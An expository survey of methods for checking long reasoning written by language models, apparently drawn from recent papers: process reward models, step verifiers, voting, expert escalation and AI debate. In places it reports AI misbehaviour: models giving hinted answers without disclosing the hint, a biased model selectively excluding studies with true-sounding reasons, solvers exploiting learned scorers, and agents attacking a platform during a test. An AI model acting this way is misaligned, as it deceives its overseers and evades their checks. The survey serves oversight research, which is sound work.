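# Verifying reasoning that language models write and carry out in words

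## What has to be checked, and why reading everything fails

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle long tasks by writing out steps in ordinary language and then following them. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, as lines of a computer program do. Such a task is a natural-language computation. It may be a contract, a proof or a review of the scientific literature, and it can run to thousands of steps.

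*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) splits the checking of a model's work into two parts. Someone must establish that the steps would solve the task the person had in mind, and also that the model carried them out correctly. The paper's motivating case is a law or a legal contract, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage therefore matters, and only human judgement can settle whether a passage is right. The paper contrasts such documents, which have no final score, with the game of Go, where it is easy to see who has won at the end even though no human player can tell the program AlphaZero which move to make next.

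A third question, from a separate line of research, is whether the written text produced the answer at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025 planted hints in their prompts, and that the models often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, point out that a text may be easy to check but have had no influence on the answer, or may have driven the answer but be too vague to check.

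### One plan and three ways for it to fail

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras work with the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives a model a plan in four parts:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only the studies of sufficient quality. That means none with clear methodological flaws, and only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
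3. Pool the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that lets the true effect differ from study to study.
4. Use meta-regression, which relates the results to features of the studies, to measure where the differences between them come from.

In a second version the researcher only asks the question, and the model writes the plan, justifies it and then executes it.

Suppose the researcher cares about what students remember a year later, but the plan includes only trials that measured exam results. Caffeine might raise those results just by keeping students awake during the exam, so the model could carry out every step perfectly and still answer a different question. That mistake is the researcher's in the first version of the example, but in the second it is the model's, and somebody has to notice it.

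The execution can also fail when the plan is fine. Suppose the model misreads a four-week trial as a six-week one in part 2 and keeps it. The pooled figure will be wrong even if the statistics in parts 3 and 4 are flawless, because it includes a study that should have been excluded.

The remaining failure is harder to see. Suppose the researcher hints that they hope caffeine works, and this biases the model towards that answer before it has looked at any study. The model then excludes the unfavourable trials, citing a real flaw in each, but ignores similar flaws in the favourable ones. Someone who checks the stated reasons for exclusion will find them all true, but the text doesn't mention the bias that decided the selection.

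How much this last failure matters depends on the task. A complete mathematical proof establishes its conclusion no matter how the model arrived at it. The failure does matter in the caffeine review, because a reader trusts that the model applied the same standard to every study. It also matters to anyone who reads the text to predict what the model will do next time.

### Transcript, solver, verifier, oracle

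The transcript is the full written record of the steps. Formally, it is a string of symbols, one for each step, with the final answer at the end. Each symbol depends on a limited set of earlier ones, so to check whether the model was right to keep one trial, a person can read that trial and the criteria in part 2 and ignore the thousands of other lines.

The solver is the model that writes and carries out the steps. Researchers call it the prover when it has to defend its result under fixed rules. The verifier is a person, a weaker model or an ordinary program that checks the result with less effort than it took to produce.

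An oracle is a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. Human judgement is the main case, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count search results, sensor readings and the output of outside software. One example of an oracle question is whether a study contains a clear methodological flaw. The solver answers it by predicting what people would say. The verifier can ask people directly, but their time is expensive, so most work on this problem tries to limit the number of such questions.

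### What reading costs

In this field, a check is "scalable" if the effort it takes grows much more slowly than the task does.

Reading everything fails that test. An expert who spends one minute on each step would need about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, to check a transcript of 10,000 steps. Real checking can be much slower. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps from model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. The grading took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take some 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

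Giving a single verdict on a whole proof takes less time. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports about 90 hours of human effort for 864 proofs, or about six minutes each. But these were 48 attempts at each of 18 problems, so a reader had to understand each problem only once.

All this effort produces a verdict on only one piece of work, and training a model takes a great many verdicts. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to decide, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. The model outputs one yes or no for each law. An expert who read all the records to check those answers would have produced a single training example.

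This problem has already come up outside training. In 2026 the research nonprofit METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts, which contained as much text as 10,000 typical novels. They had to let AI systems do most of the reading.

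In theory, a human might need to check very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the work of oversight by how many bits of the record a judge must inspect. They prove that when two ideal debaters argue over a computation, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the computation's size. For a million elementary logical operations, their bound is 23 bits. This shows how little work oversight might take, but it doesn't measure the work required today because no real model is an ideal debater.

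### Why a low error rate is not enough

The usual argument for checking even a model that rarely errs is that small error rates compound over many steps. As an illustration, suppose each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent. Then all *N* steps are right with probability *p*^*N*. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000.

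*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to some level *s*. The answer is ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long.

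Real errors are not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independence as a useful null model without empirical confirmation, and finds that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong. The Hard2Verify grades also show errors clustering. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, got 58% of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. If its errors were independent, it would have done even worse, getting a nine-step solution entirely right less than 1% of the time. Part of the reason for the clustering is the grading, which marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, so one error can make every later step count as wrong.

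Errors do not have to accumulate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by giving each small step to separate model calls and choosing each move by vote. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every call receives the same known strategy and each move has one correct answer, unlike a question such as "Is this study clearly flawed?"

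Catching errors after they happen may therefore matter most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of collapsing. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if errors are never repaired, compared with about six in ten if each step has a 25% chance of repairing a run that contains an error.

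Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using Claude as the annotator. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. So the information a checker needs is often in the transcript well before anything looks wrong. They excluded seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters because, they said, neither a human nor a model reads those in one pass.

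### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The easiest way to avoid reading the steps is to check only the final answer. Much of the recent progress in model reasoning came from doing this in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 if it does not. A process reward is the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T, with one score for each of the *T* steps.

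Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever an answer key exists, but they don't show which step caused a success or a failure. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) raises two further objections from mathematics. A model can reach the right number through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel, and still be rewarded. And a proof has no final number to compare, because the derivation is itself the result. Models rewarded for final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often judged invalid proofs to be sound. Outcome rewards also do little to make the answer depend on the written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained a small model this way on 40 tasks, the influence of its written reasoning on its answers decreased on 19 of them.

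The caffeine review has no answer key either, so an outcome reward has nothing to compare the conclusion with. A process reward could penalize the step where the model included the four-week trial. But then someone has to score the steps, which brings back the work of reading them. A badly designed step score is also easier for a model to exploit than a comparison with a known answer.

### Interactive proofs

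Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, offers a way to check work without redoing it. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim, and the verifier asks questions the prover cannot predict.

In a textbook illustration, a colour-blind person holds two pens that look the same to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person, who is the verifier, hides the pens, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend answers correctly every time. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the verifier good evidence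 of a difference they cannot see.

Such a procedure needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least *c* when the prover is honest. Soundness means that the verifier accepts false claims with at most some small probability *s*, whatever a dishonest prover tries. In the pen example, *c* is 1 and *s* is below one in a million. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require only that *c* be above one half and *s* below it, and their debate procedure achieves a *c* of 3/5 and an *s* of 2/5 when human judgements vary from person to person. Repeating the procedure improves on those odds, and the majority verdict of 101 independent runs is right about 98% of the time.

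The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check very long computations through conversation of this kind. The theorem covers only tasks with an exact mathematical definition, and it fails once the computation may consult an oracle, such as human judgement. Roughly, the proof works by rewriting the computation as algebra and testing the algebra at random points, and nobody can write human judgement as a formula. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe this gap as the reason researchers turned to a second, competing prover.

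### Four proposals and what each takes on trust

Four proposals aim to reduce the work of checking tasks like the caffeine review. The first is to have another model check each step, so the reader must trust that model to catch errors the solver missed. The second is debate, in which two models dispute the steps and a judge rules on the point where they disagree. Chen, Kalai and Xi note that this relies on the two models being equally able and on one of them being truthful. They propose spot-checking a single model instead, which needs no truthful opponent but does need the result to be robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong oracle answers would not change it. Guan and colleagues reduce the work of spot-checking by returning the model to an earlier state between questions, so the reader must also trust that it has kept no record of them elsewhere. The fourth proposal is to translate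 the steps into formal logic. In *LogicTrack* (2026), for example, a model rewrites each step as a formal statement, and a logic solver, which is a conventional program, tests whether the conclusion follows. The reader must trust that each formal statement means the same as the original sentence and that the premises are true.

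## Checking every step with another model

In the first proposal, a second model (the critic) checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it.

Checking each step separately is attractive because a critic needs only the few earlier lines that the step depends on, whereas judging a finished solution requires reading all of it. Checking also seems to be easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mark their own solutions to olympiad problems. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, though, because a model that accepted every step without reading it would get the same share right in judging as in writing.

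A critic that finds the first error also identifies what the solver needs to fix. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) passed their critic's comments on rejected steps back to the solver. The solver's average accuracy across four sets of maths problems kept rising with further rounds of revision.

### Building a process reward model

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. To train one, researchers must first decide what counts as a step. The simplest rule is to split the text at every blank line. Zhao and colleagues found that this rule ignores meaning and can split the text too finely, so they started each solution with the words "Step 1:" and let the solver number the remaining steps.

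Each step then needs a label, right or wrong, which people can supply only slowly. Another method needs no human labels for the steps and uses only the known final answer. A model starts from the step in question and finishes the solution *K* times. If *c* of those continuations reach the known answer, then *c*/*K* estimates how promising the step is. A false step can score well because the solver sometimes recovers from it, and a correct step in a hard problem may score zero because every continuation fails. Pandit and colleagues also object in principle that such labels measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. The method also needs an answer key, which the caffeine review does not have.

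During training, the model takes a step and everything before it as input and outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1. The label *r* is 1 if the step is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −[*r* ln *s* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *s*)], which is small when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the step scores to get one score for the whole solution. Each step score estimates the probability that a step is right if all the earlier ones are, so the product estimates the probability that the whole solution is right. Another common choice is to use the lowest step score, which treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes taking the average.

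### Five steps about one trial

Suppose the solver has to decide whether a trial belongs in the caffeine review and, if it does, record the result. The trial ran for four weeks, so the solver should leave it out. The solver writes five steps, and a process reward model scores them.

| Step | What the solver wrote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers assigned students at random, so this is a randomised controlled trial. | 0.98 |
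| 2 | The outcome is the final exam mark, as the criteria require. | 0.97 |
| 3 | The trial ran from 3 March to 31 March, which is six weeks. | 0.30 |
| 4 | It meets every criterion, so the review should include it. | 0.90 |
| 5 | Mean marks were 74 with caffeine and 70 without, a difference of 4. | 0.96 |

The error is in step 3. Step 4 still scores well because it would be right if step 3 were. The product of the scores is about 0.25 and the minimum is 0.30, so either would count heavily against the solution. The average is 0.82, which nearly hides the mistake. If the verifier rejects any step that scores below 0.5, it returns step 3 as the first error, and the solver can keep the first two steps and start again from step 3.

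Multiplying the step scores penalizes long transcripts. Two hundred sound steps that score 0.99 each have a product of 0.13, so a flawless transcript of that length would rank below this flawed one. Using the minimum score avoids this problem but ignores how small doubts about many steps add up.

Suppose step 3 is part of the training data. If its label is 0, the score of 0.30 gives a loss of −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, while a score of 0.90 would have given a loss of 2.30. But the label may be wrong. Suppose 8 of 10 continuations from the end of step 2 reach the right answer, but only 1 of 10 from the end of step 3 does, because in that one the solver happens to reread the dates. A rule that accepts any step with at least one successful continuation would label step 3 as right. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the success rate after the step by the rate before it. Here the ratio is 0.1/0.8,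 or about 0.13, which is below their cut-off of 0.8, so step 3 gets the label 0.

They tested the change on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which the verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero. The new labels raised their verifier's score from 73.2 to 75.2. A stricter cut-off of 1.0, which requires every step to improve the odds, lowered it to 72.3.

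### From 800,000 labels to 8,000

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made process reward models widely known. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for single steps. They used their model to select the best of many attempts at each problem, and the selected attempts solved 78% of a subset of MATH, a set of competition math problems.

Few groups can pay for that many labels, so most later work tries to use fewer or none. Labels from continuations were one substitute. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another, called PRIME, which derives step scores from the correctness of final answers and keeps updating the scorer on the solver's new attempts. Both substitutes seem to produce less accurate scorers. In the ProcessBench results that Zhao and colleagues collected, one seven-billion-parameter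 model scored 56.5 after training on Lightman's labels, but 28.9 after training on a larger set of labels from continuations. EurusPRM, which is built on the same idea as PRIME, scored about 31.

Step scores have also been less useful as training rewards than researchers hoped. Pandit and colleagues describe the gain over outcome rewards as limited, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver can exploit a learned scorer's errors. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that benchmarks test whether a process reward model can find the first error, but training usually maximises the model's raw scores.

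Newer verifiers reason in writing before they give a verdict. An ordinary reasoning model can do this without special training, but Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found the results unreliable. Changing a few words of the instruction could move the ProcessBench score by three or four points. Some checks looped until they reached the length limit, and in others the model started solving the problem instead of checking the given solution.

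To fix this, they had a reasoning model check solutions from Lightman's dataset and kept 1,000 written checks in which every verdict matched the human label. Those checks cover about 8,000 steps, or roughly 1% of the labels. Fine-tuning even their largest model on them took only a few hours on one graphics processor. On ProcessBench, the resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, scored up to eight points higher than a classifier that started from the same base model and trained on 712,000 of Lightman's labels. The small training set was probably enough because the base model could already reason about mathematics and mainly had to learn to stay on task. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that they filtered only by verdict, so a check that reached the right verdict for a bad reason could still have entered the training data.

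GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues' verifier, also runs code. For each step, it writes an analysis in words and a short Python program to test the step, then reads the program's output before judging the step. Its score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". The seven-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one check per step and 80.5 with a majority vote of eight. A model trained on the same examples that answered without reasoning scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the reasoning in words, which scored 79.3 on its own with eight checks per step. Adding code raised that by about one point.

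### Checking steps against written rules

Where a task already has detailed rules, an ordinary program can replace the critic. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) tests this on rating the risk that a flaw in a clinical trial has biased its result, a task very similar to part 2 of the caffeine plan. Guidelines for medical reviews break the task into fixed questions, such as whether the report mentions randomisation, what method the researchers used, and whether anyone could have predicted which group a patient would join. A decision tree then turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

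The solver has to write out each question and its answer. The program rewards it for asking the right question at each step, answering it correctly and reaching the right final rating. If the solver gets one of three answers wrong but still reaches the right rating, it loses a third of the marks for its answers, whereas a reward based only on the outcome would give it full marks.

Before training, a seven-billion-parameter model correctly rated 32.9% of the cases in the main test set. Training on final ratings alone raised this to 81.5%, and adding the step checks raised it to 87.9%. On two other test sets, the step checks added only about two and four points. The step checks had a clearer effect on consistency. The final rating followed from the model's own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model without this training.

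Pronesti and colleagues also tried having language models score the steps. Accuracy then reached at most 78.2%, which is lower than with no step reward, although the paper's text describes it as an improvement. Unreliable step scores may therefore be worse than none. The rule checks also could not replace an answer key, because accuracy fell to 40.2% without the reward for the final rating.

The program's checks are also only as accurate as the reference answers to the intermediate questions. Llama 3.1 405B wrote those answers, and people verified its annotations. If the model misread how a trial assigned its patients and nobody noticed, the program would treat the wrong answer as correct.

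### Proofs and the errors that critics miss

Mathematical proofs have no such list of questions. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a model both to write proofs and to find faults in them. Because a critic can invent faults, they added a check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults are real. They also rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As the proofs became harder to judge, the team spent more computation on each check and used the verdicts as new training labels, without human annotators. With automatic labelling, any error the verifier consistently overlooks can enter the training data as correct. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) write in *Verify to Amplify* that a learned verifier of this kind was an integral part of gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

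Hard2Verify gives some idea of how much verifiers overlook. Nearly four in five of its olympiad problems are open-ended, so a verifier cannot simply compare the result with a memorized answer. The table lists Hard2Verify scores for finding the first error, reported by Pandit and colleagues, and ProcessBench scores, reported by them and by Zhao and colleagues.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
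|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 74.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 verifiers, with 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when it had to judge every step and the researchers worked out the first error from its verdicts. The weak verifiers failed because they passed almost everything. In one case a solver proved an equation at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The human graders objected, but the verifier, a model from ByteDance, accepted the step.

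The open model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 to 74.6 at judging single steps when it reasoned at length instead of briefly. But a smaller model did hardly better when it took the majority verdict of up to 16 quick checks than when it made only one. Zhao and colleagues found that voting did help on ProcessBench, which is easier, so the benefit of voting seems to depend on whether the verifier can detect the error at all.

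These scores date from October 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so today's verifiers would probably do better. But solvers have improved too, and better solvers make errors that are harder to find. All three models that Pandit and colleagues compared caught errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, than in that of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors.

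### What a step verifier can guarantee

Balcan and colleagues formally define step checking. A verifier takes a problem and the first *ℓ* steps of a solution, and outputs yes if step *ℓ* is valid, assuming that the earlier steps are. It checks the first step, then the first two, and so on. It accepts the solution if every output is yes, and otherwise returns the position of the first no. Its outputs after the first faulty step don't matter.

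The theory assumes that correctness is local, meaning that a step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps alone. It also assumes that some verifier in a known class always agrees with the human expert. This is a weak sense of "local", because the verifier may read every earlier step. If it did so at each of 10,000 steps, it would read about 50 million steps in total. The method takes little computation only when each step depends on a few earlier ones and the verifier can identify them.

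Balcan and colleagues study a verifier that learns as it works. It sees one solution at a time, in any order, names the first error and then finds out whether it was right. Accepting a wrong step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a right one is a completeness mistake. Soundness mistakes are usually worse, since later steps build on the error, while a solver whose good step is rejected can try again. The verifier therefore tries to make as few mistakes as possible overall while staying within a fixed limit on soundness mistakes. Balcan and colleagues define the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension and prove, with matching upper and lower bounds, that it determines the smallest achievable number of mistakes.

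They also prove that allowing one more soundness mistake can prevent any number of completeness mistakes. For example, suppose that exactly one of 1,000 kinds of inference is invalid and the verifier isn't told which. If it may never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each kind the first time it appears, which can mean 999 false alarms. A verifier that may make one soundness mistake can accept everything until that mistake reveals the invalid kind.

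A good verifier can also turn a weak solver into a strong one. A solver that finds a correct next step one time in ten would complete a ten-step solution unaided about once in ten billion attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 50 tries at each step, it would succeed about 95% of the time. Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result for learned, imperfect verifiers. The rate of soundness mistakes (accepting a wrong step) limits how often the combined system gives a wrong solution. That rate and the rate of completeness mistakes (rejecting a correct step) both affect how often the system gives up.

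The verifier should learn from the solutions it will check, because its verdicts change what the solver writes next. Balcan and colleagues compare this with training only on records of an expert checking the solver. With the same number of examples, a verifier trained on records can have a much higher rate of soundness errors. The gap can grow in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the class of possible verifiers is.

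The definition doesn't require a step to make progress toward the answer. Fadeeva and colleagues give the example of a solver that restates the problem or lists its constraints. A step verifier scores these steps highly because they are correct, even though they bring the answer no closer. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore add a second model that predicts whether the solution so far is likely to end in the right answer. They train it on continuations, which measure that likelihood. They also warn against always following the highest-scoring steps, because a wider search is more likely to find a step that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

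### When to call in an expensive check

A fast critic can pass doubtful steps to a human expert or a slower, more reliable test. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out which steps to pass on. The critic gives each step a score *w* between 0 and 1. They prove that if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the steps that score 0.8 are right, an optimal policy needs only two thresholds. It rejects steps below the lower one, accepts steps above the upper one and sends the rest to the expert or slower test.

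The thresholds follow from the losses assigned to checks and errors. Suppose an expensive check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong step as a loss of 10, and rejecting a right step as a loss of 2. Accepting a step with score *w* then has an expected loss of 10(1 − *w*), and rejecting it has an expected loss of 2*w*. The expected loss is lowest if we accept the step when *w* is above 0.9, reject it when *w* is below 0.5, and ask the expert when *w* is between those values.

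To be useful, a critic has to be sharp as well as calibrated, which means that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If 70% of all steps are right, a critic that gives every step a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not separate right steps from wrong ones. With the costs above, every step would go to the expert.

Real critics are rarely well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that does not rely on calibration. The user limits the share of wrong steps that the system accepts without an expert check and the share of right steps that it rejects without one. The algorithm adjusts the thresholds whenever an expert check shows whether a step is right. It also sends the expert a few random cases in which the critic's score looks decisive, because otherwise it could not detect that the critic had become overconfident. They prove that both error rates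 exceed the chosen limits by at most a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. The proof holds for a critic of any quality, though a poor one will send more work to the expert.

In an experiment with small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move with the stronger, more resource-intensive check solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The weak check alone solved 33.6%. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, 46% fewer. On the hardest MATH problems, the weak check's scores were less decisive and the reduction was smaller. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8.

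The guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If a critic for the caffeine review were excellent at checking arithmetic but poor at judging study design, the overall error rate could stay within its limit even though nearly all the errors it accepted concerned study design.

### Asking again and counting votes

Another check that takes little compute is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, used this check in a million-move Towers of Hanoi run. For each move, the system kept calling the model until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other.

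The probability that the vote picks the right answer is easy to calculate if only two answers compete and the calls are independent. Let *p* be the probability that a call gives the right answer. Voting stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead. The remaining votes are split evenly and favour neither answer, so the odds that the winner is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, which is a probability of 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

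Suppose each call is wrong 1% of the time. The odds in favour of the winner are then 99^*k* to 1, which is about 970,000 to 1 for *k* = 3 and 96 million to 1 for *k* = 4. The puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and the chance of getting all of them right is about 34% with *k* = 3 and about 99% with *k* = 4. Raising *k* from 3 to 4 adds only about one call per move. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

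The actual run used *k* = 3 and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate was closer to one in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives the run about a 99.9% chance of finishing without errors, and it made no errors.

The formula assumes independence, however. Suppose the model gets one particular move right only 40% of the time. More voting then makes the right answer less likely to win, with its chance falling from 23% at *k* = 3 to 16% at *k* = 4 and less than 2% at *k* = 10. A single such move would probably ruin the run, but it would barely change the average error rate that the researchers measured beforehand.

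Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this problem. If errors had been independent, they would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. When they counted every answer, including long and badly formatted ones, they found many more such moves. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly one time in ten. The system therefore discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

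Voting on the caffeine review would be harder. The puzzle system counts answers as the same only if they match exactly, but two sound assessments of a trial will use different words, so another model would have to decide whether they agree. Shared errors are also more likely. If a report says a course lasted "half a semester" and the model always takes that to mean six weeks, every call will include the trial and the vote will be unanimous. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question or using different models, which helps only if the new wording or model avoids the same mistake.

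## Having two models dispute the steps

Asking again doesn't reveal a mistake that every call makes, and a critic can miss an error without leaving any sign that it did. Debate rewards a second model for finding an error, so it has an incentive to keep looking. The judge checks only the step that the second model disputes, so the reasoning can run to thousands of steps, more than the judge could ever check.

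### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game for two models, which may be copies of the same one. Both see a question and state an answer. They may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The models train by playing this game, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself.

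The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy, because a good opponent can expose anything false. Irving and colleagues say that experiments must show where it holds. They add that the debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute.

The paper's first example is the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, temperatures and much else, but the debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. If Alice abandons that line and proposes Hawaii instead, she loses.

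The same rule could settle a dispute about a proof that is thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check. Alice can't switch to a different lemma when she loses the point, because she claimed to have found the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this example, since the inference may involve concepts the judge has never encountered.

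### What ideal debaters could settle

To find out how much a debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program *H*, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

If one model offers an argument *x* for its answer to the question *q*, the program can settle every question of the form "is there an *x* that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts?" These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the program can settle harder questions, of the form "is there an *x* that *H* accepts whatever *y* the opponent chooses?" Each further turn adds another choice to the question. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial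 amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that every such problem has a fast judge for which perfect play always gives the right answer.

They illustrate this with counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she says four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob picks the upper half. Alice has to divide the three primes again, and says two are from 8 to 11 and one is from 12 to 15. Bob picks 8 to 11, where the only prime is 11. Alice says there is one prime in 8 to 9 and one in 10 to 11, and Bob picks 8 to 9. She has to say which of these two numbers is prime, and chooses 9. The judge checks 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and rules against her.

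The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number. Halving also works for any step-by-step computation. Alice states the result at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half. After 40 rounds, they have narrowed a computation of a trillion steps to a single step.

### Why debate still works with human judgement

Shamir's theorem (IP = PSPACE) gives a single prover the same power as two debaters, but it fails once the computation consults people. The halving argument still works because it doesn't depend on what happens inside a step. It narrows the dispute to one step, and if that step is a question for people, the judge asks them. Complexity theorists say that the debate result "relativizes", meaning that it remains true when everyone can consult the same oracle.

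Suppose a task asks people 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the result is yes if the number of yeses is odd. One false answer in the prover's record reverses the result. With a single prover, a verifier that checks 20 answers at random has only a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check all 1,000 to be certain. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can avoid this problem for every computation. In a debate, the opponent identifies the false answer, and the judge checks it by asking one question.

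### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To count the primes below 2^1000 exactly, for example, the honest side would need about 2^500 steps by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. No real model can run that many steps, so a debate that the honest side can win only by running them is no use for training or checking real models.

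Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than the task takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, and the verifier must do far less work than either debater.

Since the debaters only predict what people would say, only the verifier's questions count as human effort.

When every question has one fixed answer, the protocol has three steps. Model A defends the result, model B opposes it, and V is the verifier.

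1. A writes out the full transcript, ending with the answer.
2. B names one location in it, along with the earlier entries on which that location depends.
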